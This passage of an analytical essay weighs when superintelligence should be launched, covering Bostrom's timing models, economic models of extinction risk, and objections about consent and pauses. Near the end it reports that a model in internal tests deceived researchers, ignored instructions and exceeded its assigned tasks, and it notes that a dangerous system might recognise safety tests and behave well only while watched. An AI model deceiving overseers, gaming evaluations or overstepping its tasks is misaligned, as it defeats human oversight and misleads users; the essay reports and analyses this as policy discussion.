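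The longer waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because today's population would age during the delay. If its death rate had risen to 1.1% a year by launch, the threshold would be about 9%, and a risk that started at 50% would take about 16 years to fall to it, still far longer than Bostrom's 9.4 years. For any delay of less than about two decades, his main model overstates the loss from waiting.

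The best time to launch also depends on how long people would live afterwards. With Bostrom's own death rate and safety progress of 10% a year, the risk threshold for launching is 19% if people would live another 1,400 years, 13% if they would live another 120, and 6% if they would live another 60. The 120-year figure is roughly what the average person would have left with Amodei's lifespan of 150 years. For a starting risk of 50%, the waits are 9, 13 and 20 years respectively.

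The time between the launch and the arrival of cures barely affects the threshold. Bostrom assumes that death rates fall immediately, which is unrealistic given how long drug trials take. But if they fell ten years after the launch, the threshold would drop only from 18.6% to 18.5%, because delaying the launch by a year would still delay everything after it by a year.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

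So far a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as this year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than a present one. At 3% a year, a remaining life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 44%.

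When waiting is possible, discounting changes the best launch time most if safety improves slowly. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years.

The best launch date comes sooner if superintelligence would also make life better. Bostrom measures this improvement in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year by how good the person's health or life is. If life after the launch were twice as good as now, the best wait would fall from 11.3 years to 6.7. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life doesn't improve, but shortens it from 7.7 years to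 5.7 if life becomes twice as good.

But a better life can justify only so much risk. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, the risk threshold for launching never rises above 34%, however good life after the launch would be. If the risk starts at 50%, people should still wait at least three and a half years, because the better chance of reaching that life outweighs the value lost to death and discounting during the wait.

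Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or double their remaining years. Drawing on surveys in health economics, he assumes that the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74, so each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. Someone with these preferences would accept the coin toss only if winning gave them at least slightly more than two and a half times their remaining years. This assumption lengthens the best wait before launch from 6.7 years to 8.4, by which time the risk has fallen to about 21%.

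That effect is small, given how important caution about death is. The surveys measured how people compare ordinary lengths of life, and nobody knows how they would feel about risking death for a chance to live for centuries. Someone who would not risk death for any number of extra years would wait far longer to launch superintelligence.

### A pause once the system exists

In these models safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks progress would be fastest after someone builds a superintelligence and just before its general release, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. He assumes safety work would remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the next year. The rate would then fall to 5% or 10% a year for five years and 2% after that.

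With these figures, the first 1.3 years of a pause remove nearly half of the risk, so a risk of 50% would fall to 26%. If such a system existed today, the best pause would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%.

If superintelligence is still some years away, the best plan in Bostrom's model is often to build it sooner and then pause before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the starting risk is 50%. The best plan in the model is to build the system immediately and launch it after a 1.3-year pause, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready.

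The advice to rush and then pause is dangerous if the pause never happens. Keeping the normal pace and then pausing for 1.3 years would bring the risk down to 20%. Rushing and then pausing would leave it at 26%, and rushing without a pause would leave it at the full 50%. Bostrom himself says that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals, so a company that rushed might have no time to pause. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption, and no experiment supports the numbers. Pausing late rather than early is sensible, but hurrying until then makes sense only if someone can guarantee the pause.

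The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate before launch. If medicine had already lowered death rates to the level he expects after a launch, the best pause for a system with a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. If early versions of the technology instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause for a system with a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months.

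Developers wouldn't know the true risk when they began the pause, so another version of the model gives the starting risk seven equally likely values, which range from 1% to 99% and average 50%. Developers test the system each time they have removed another fifth of the risk, and the chance that it fails equals its true risk at that moment. Because dangerous systems fail much more often, a pass on the first day would lower the average estimate of a system's risk from 50% to about 20%.

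With repeated safety tests, developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. These gains assume that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If it could, developers would learn much less from a pass.

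### Who gains most from speed

The best time to launch differs from person to person. For someone with about ten years left to live, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's rule favors waiting about four months, until the risk reaches 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, so delaying the launch this year barely reduces that person's expected lifespan.

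Superintelligence might also improve the lives of poor and unhappy people more, which would make an earlier launch better for them. With a discount rate of 3%, the best wait is 6.7 years for someone whose life would become twice as good and 4.1 years for someone whose life would become ten times as good. Bostrom adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average, even though their populations are younger. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice recommend, should therefore prefer an earlier launch.

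Bostrom considers one view that would reverse this conclusion. Some people think that about 70 years make a full life and that more years add little. The old would then have less to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the decades they still need to reach that age. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

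The argument for launching soon is much stronger for the old and sick than for the poor. People with fatal diseases will miss the benefits if they come too late, but poor people will miss them whatever the launch date if nobody pays for their treatment. In Bostrom's model, everyone gets the longer life at once. Old people may not want to hurry, though, since many care more about their grandchildren's safety than about their own extra years. Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out, because grandchildren love their grandparents too.

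### Income against extinction

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In his first model, AI raises incomes by 10% for each year that people use it, but each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls this percentage, and the 2% that he tries as an alternative, "completely made up". People should keep using the AI until:

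value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. The left side is about 6, because Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and the average American consumes $40,000 a year. Since 6 is less than 10, using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, they will pay more to stay alive, so the left side rises, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches 10. If the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5, which is already less than 6, so they should never start.

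How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, and people should use the AI for 40 years. This makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% chance of extinction.

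Many economists think γ is closer to 2 than to 1. If γ is 2, even infinite income would make a year of life only a sixth better than an average American's year now. Someone who already lives comfortably has little reason to risk death for more income. Poor people have much more to gain from extra income, so in this model too they should accept more risk than the rich.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at launch, and AI can also lengthen lives. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

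| γ | Incomes grow 10% a year | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make a large difference because they don't lose value the way extra income does. Halving the death rate lowers the chance of dying and extinction raises it, so Jones can compare the two directly. With γ at 2, longer lives with no extra growth would justify an extinction risk of about 26%, and faster growth adds only 3 percentage points. People who would reject a 10% risk of extinction in exchange for wealth could therefore accept it if they believed that AI would double their lifespan. Evidence from patient trials doesn't come close to supporting that belief yet.

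Jones gets a stranger result when he gives more weight to the distant future. With γ at 2 and infinite income, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because there is more future to lose. If lives double in length, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because he keeps the birth rate fixed and longer lives therefore make the population grow faster forever. The lower death rate cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the whole future about eleven times as valuable. The result's sensitivity to such a small change in the discount rate is a reason to distrust the 91%.

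This second model treats the launch as a choice between now and never, although Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Suppose the risk is 10%, γ is 2, and AI would bring fast growth but would not lengthen lives. The highest acceptable risk is then 4.9%, so launching now would be too risky. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it will reach that level in nearly seven years. According to Bostrom, Tom Houlden has extended Jones's work to include safety progress during a pause and growth without AI. Both additions make waiting more attractive.

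In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compared the welfare people could expect in scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance. They found that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on AI safety, and that in some cases people would be better off never developing superintelligence.

### When the aim is to avoid extinction

The calculation changes again if the aim is to ensure humanity's survival rather than to lengthen the lives of people now alive. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that something other than AI, such as a war or an engineered disease, could destroy humanity, and that a successful superintelligence would end those dangers. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to the other dangers for longer.

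Binder's stopping rule has nearly the same form as Bostrom's. If b is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and r is the yearly rate at which the AI risk P falls, the best time to launch is when P = b/(r + b). In Binder's example, b is 0.1% and r is 10%, which gives a threshold of about 1%. A risk that starts at 50% would take almost 40 years to fall that low.

With the same starting risk and safety progress, the best wait is about 9 years at Bostrom's death rate, about 20 at the world's current one, and nearly 40 if only extinction matters. People who agree about how dangerous AI is could still disagree by three decades about when to launch it. Binder's result also depends on a guess about the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, which nobody can measure. If that chance were 1% instead of 0.1%, the threshold would rise to about 9% and the wait would fall to about 17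 years.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress might make extinction less likely, for two reasons. First, if a certain level of technology is dangerous, moving through it faster means spending less time in danger. For example, if the risk of extinction at that level were 0.1% a year, spending 10 years there instead of 20 would cut the total risk from about 2% to 1%. Second, richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so faster growth could lead them to take enough precautions sooner.

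Their argument is about speeding up all technologies equally, including those that make people safer, so it doesn't cover a pause in AI training during which safety research continues. They also accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough. The first reason is also weaker for superintelligence. If most of the danger comes from the launch itself, as Bostrom and Binder assume, launching sooner leaves less time to make the launch safe and doesn't shorten the dangerous period.

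## Objections to the argument from delay, and the replies

### People who do not exist yet

Fairly short waits come out best in Bostrom's recent model partly because it leaves out people who don't exist yet. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted them, estimating how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, and a life lasts about a century, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives. His larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. One star could power 10⁴² calculations a second, and a brain needs at most about 10¹⁷, so the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

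Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, and a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion. If we count only deaths among people alive today, a one-year delay must lower the risk by about 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is more than seven million times as much.

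The argument requires distant lives to count about as much as present ones, though it doesn't depend on the exact number of stars. Bostrom says he can allow for some discounting, but at a discount rate of only 1% a year, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million.

He also leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay. If that chance is 0.1% a year, Binder's example figure, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a million times the reduction required by Bostrom's figures, and about an eighth of that required by counting deaths. The impersonal view still favours longer waits, but by much less than the star counts imply.

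Bostrom already thought in 2003 that speed mattered more on the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the distant future, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But he thought it overconfident to say there is less than about a 1% chance that some of them will live that long. Even a 1% chance matters because the gain to them could be enormous, and they can only get it if the technology arrives before they die.

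Many people probably hold a view between these two. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader recalculated the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the model, if the catastrophe risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this modest concern for future people removes most of the reason to hurry. People who care only about their own years would wait eight months to launch and could expect 1,120 more years of life. The more generous group would wait 11 years and could still expect 1,008, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

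### Whether AI successors would count

In 2025 Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, challenged this appeal to future people. He argues that an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might leave a civilisation behind. It might settle the galaxy and create minds with lives worth living. Someone who cares equally about all conscious beings would then have no obvious reason to prefer a human future. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on giving the human species special weight. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but he thinks they should generally favour speed if they put the risk of extinction below about 15%, because AI could do so much for their health.

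Critics answer that we know humans are conscious but don't know whether AI is. They add that an AI willing to kill everyone probably wouldn't care about the things that make a future good. Barnett replies that we know so little about a civilisation built by such an AI that it could as easily be better than ours as worse.

His argument only works if the two futures are almost equally valuable. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one. Human extinction would then destroy a tenth of the future's value, and on Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a million years of delay. Not knowing whether AI minds can live good lives is also a reason to wait. Humans can create those minds later if they learn that such lives are possible, but nobody could correct the mistake if AI killed everyone and turned out to feel nothing.

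### Launches that go well for only some people

In Bostrom's main models, a successful launch gives everyone about 1,400 more years. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got those years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours. If the choice were to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 0.001%.

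That case is extreme, because companies can usually earn more by selling a treatment widely. But if one person in ten got the longer life, the same calculation would allow a risk of 77%. The other nine would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit, and an average can't show whether they would agree to that.

Another reader pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as a small group using AI to hold everyone else in servitude forever. Someone replied that machines would remove the economic reason for servitude, but some people also enjoy power for its own sake. Bostrom's models include only two outcomes, death and a good long life. If waiting would also lower the risk of something worse than death, the best wait would be longer than the models imply.

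### Consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that nobody may take such a gamble for other people without broad agreement. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

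Comparing the gamble on advanced AI to risking a passenger's life to gain five minutes makes the gamble look worse than it is. For a passenger with 40 years to live, a 1% chance of death is an expected loss of 146 days. That is far too much to risk for five minutes, but it might be worth risking for several extra decades of health. Consent still matters when the gamble is good, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation expected to give the patient 20 more years.

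Medical consent is hard to apply to a whole planet. If everyone has a veto, one person can stop any project that affects the world, and without a veto some people face the risk against their will. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

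The best reply is that people haven't consented to a delay either, and some would die because of it. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader called a delayed cure a forgone benefit rather than a harm. Another answered that a government that blocks AI companies is like someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint. That comparison is only partly fair, because the surgeon has a treatment ready and wouldn't endanger anyone else by using it. But before people vote on superintelligence, they should know what they might lose by waiting as well as what they might risk by going ahead.

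Häggström also doubts that people value long life as the models assume. He expects the average person would think it mad to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. He argued that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand.

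There is little evidence on what people want. Most Americans who take a side on the pace of AI prefer caution, but pollsters haven't told them what they might lose by waiting. In 2019 Stefan Schubert and his colleagues found that most people don't judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way, but most do when told to assume that the future would otherwise be very good.

Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a risk of up to 2% that AI wipes out humanity, partly because AI might prevent other disasters. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If 35 models each carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after the last one. This calculation is too pessimistic if most new models are only slightly more capable than the one before, but the warning is sound because companies release models one at a time.

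Bostrom replied to Kulveit that he treats the person-affecting view as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views share influence, and not as the correct view. He thinks it useful to work out what each view implies. Patients also decide better once someone has calculated the risks, whoever makes the final decision. He wrote in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

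Häggström calls Bostrom's postponing of the impersonal view a "deniability clause". This is harsh, since philosophers often examine one view at a time. But Bostrom ended the paper with practical advice, to build quickly and pause late. An official could easily remember that advice and forget that it leaves out future generations.

### What a pause would leave alone

The table shows what a pause in training more capable AI would do to some of the benefits.

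| Benefit | Effect of a pause in training |
|---|---|
| Breast screening, tutoring, better use of power lines | Untouched, and depends on adoption |
| Drugs already in patient trials | Untouched, because the trials set the date |
| Protein design, plasma control | Mostly untouched, because specialised programs do much of the work |
| AI that reliably chooses the right drug target | Postponed |
| Fast growth from machines that do most work | Postponed |
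| Treatment for people who die before a postponed cure arrives | Lost |

Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom compares superintelligence with little besides the status quo. One called this a false choice, arguing that AI could bring ambitious benefits without being both general and autonomous. Others suggested ageing research or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of one day reviving them) as alternatives.

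Bostrom agrees that such advances would justify a longer wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he imagines people becoming confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence might then make sense, because people would be less likely to die in that time than they are in ten years at today's death rates. But he points out that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. A critic noted that he never estimates how likely a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. The gap is serious because a high probability could move the best launch date by decades.

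Those who favour speed can reply that the largest gains require AI with general research ability. Choosing better drug targets takes broad scientific judgement, and slowing ageing would presumably take more. General models can also improve specialised ones.

This reply is convincing, so a pause would postpone the largest benefits but preserve many modest ones. How much it preserves depends on when it starts. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, while one now would leave them with far better models, whose value for medicine is still mostly unknown.

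### How a pause could go wrong

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Developers might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. Governments that had agreed to stop might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. If the rules exempted national security, work would shift from companies to the military, with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might reject a later one when it was needed.

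AI could also improve suddenly once a pause ended. If chips and methods kept improving during a four-year pause in training, and together made training three times cheaper each year, the same money would buy 81 times as much training at the end of the pause as at the start. People would then have to deal with a much more capable system without having learned from the models in between.

A short pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps putting off getting in. It could happen even if everyone acts rationally. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they can wait at little risk to themselves, and by the time they are old, others in the same position will have replaced them. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require enough surveillance and control to push the world towards totalitarian government.

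A supporter of a pause answered most of the list in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global dictatorship, and the supporter thinks that large data centres are no harder to control. In this view, secret work would mean that the pause had failed, so it isn't an objection to a pause that succeeds. The supporter expected a proper pause to stop progress in chips and methods too, so that no sudden jump would follow. The pause would end when the world agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking.

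The nuclear comparison is reasonable for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. It is much weaker for methods, because a few researchers can improve them on a few computers. Stopping that work would take far more intrusive enforcement, so supporters of a pause may have to accept either some risk of a sudden jump or heavier policing than they expect. If ending the pause requires worldwide agreement, any large country could prolong it. A government deciding whether to pause also has to consider how likely the pause is to fail and how much harm failure would do.

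Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to do safety work. This needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but at present that would take only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese developers were level, both sides could suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. This looks the most promising of the options he describes, because it would allow more time than one company's pause and would be less likely than an open-ended ban to become permanent.

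### Other dangers that AI could reduce

Waiting also leaves people exposed to dangers that advanced AI might reduce. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could help governments avoid wars, foresee the results of major decisions and counter new biological weapons. If such dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the total risk over 50 years is about 5%, and at 1% a year it is about 40%. Even someone who cared only about humanity's survival could therefore accept a chance of several per cent that launching a superintelligence would cause extinction, if it would otherwise end these dangers.

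This is a better argument against a permanent ban than against a short pause. If the risk is 0.1% a year, a five-year pause would add only about half a percentage point. AI can also create such dangers. Bostrom himself thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates suddenly than to lower them, for example by helping people make biological weapons. Pausing before such systems exist would postpone that danger, but pausing just after they appear would prolong it, which counts against his advice to hurry first and pause late.

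### Choices made in 2026

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed the decision. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that during internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

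Customers went without a model that was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but they also avoided an agent that might have misled them or used their accounts without permission. They lost little, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, only weeks after the planned October launch. OpenAI stopped only the release, so its research could continue. The decision is evidence that a company will give up a single release for safety, but we can't infer from it whether one would accept a delay of a year.

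On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

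Such an agreement would trade speed for evidence of safety. The largest benefits would arrive only slightly late if good safeguards came quickly, but if the safeguards never came, the limits would amount to a permanent ban on superintelligence. OpenAI would lose nothing by merely proposing the agreement, because the delay would begin only if other laboratories agreed and someone then reached a limit.

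The laboratories would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. Anthropic gave up some secrecy by publishing them, but did not slow its work. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that using it as the measure would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

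Bostrom expected this kind of difficulty. He wrote that rules allowing development once a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that the standards would be hard to define precisely enough. If perplexity is as poor a measure as Kaplan thinks, limits based on it could hold back useful models while letting dangerous ones through.
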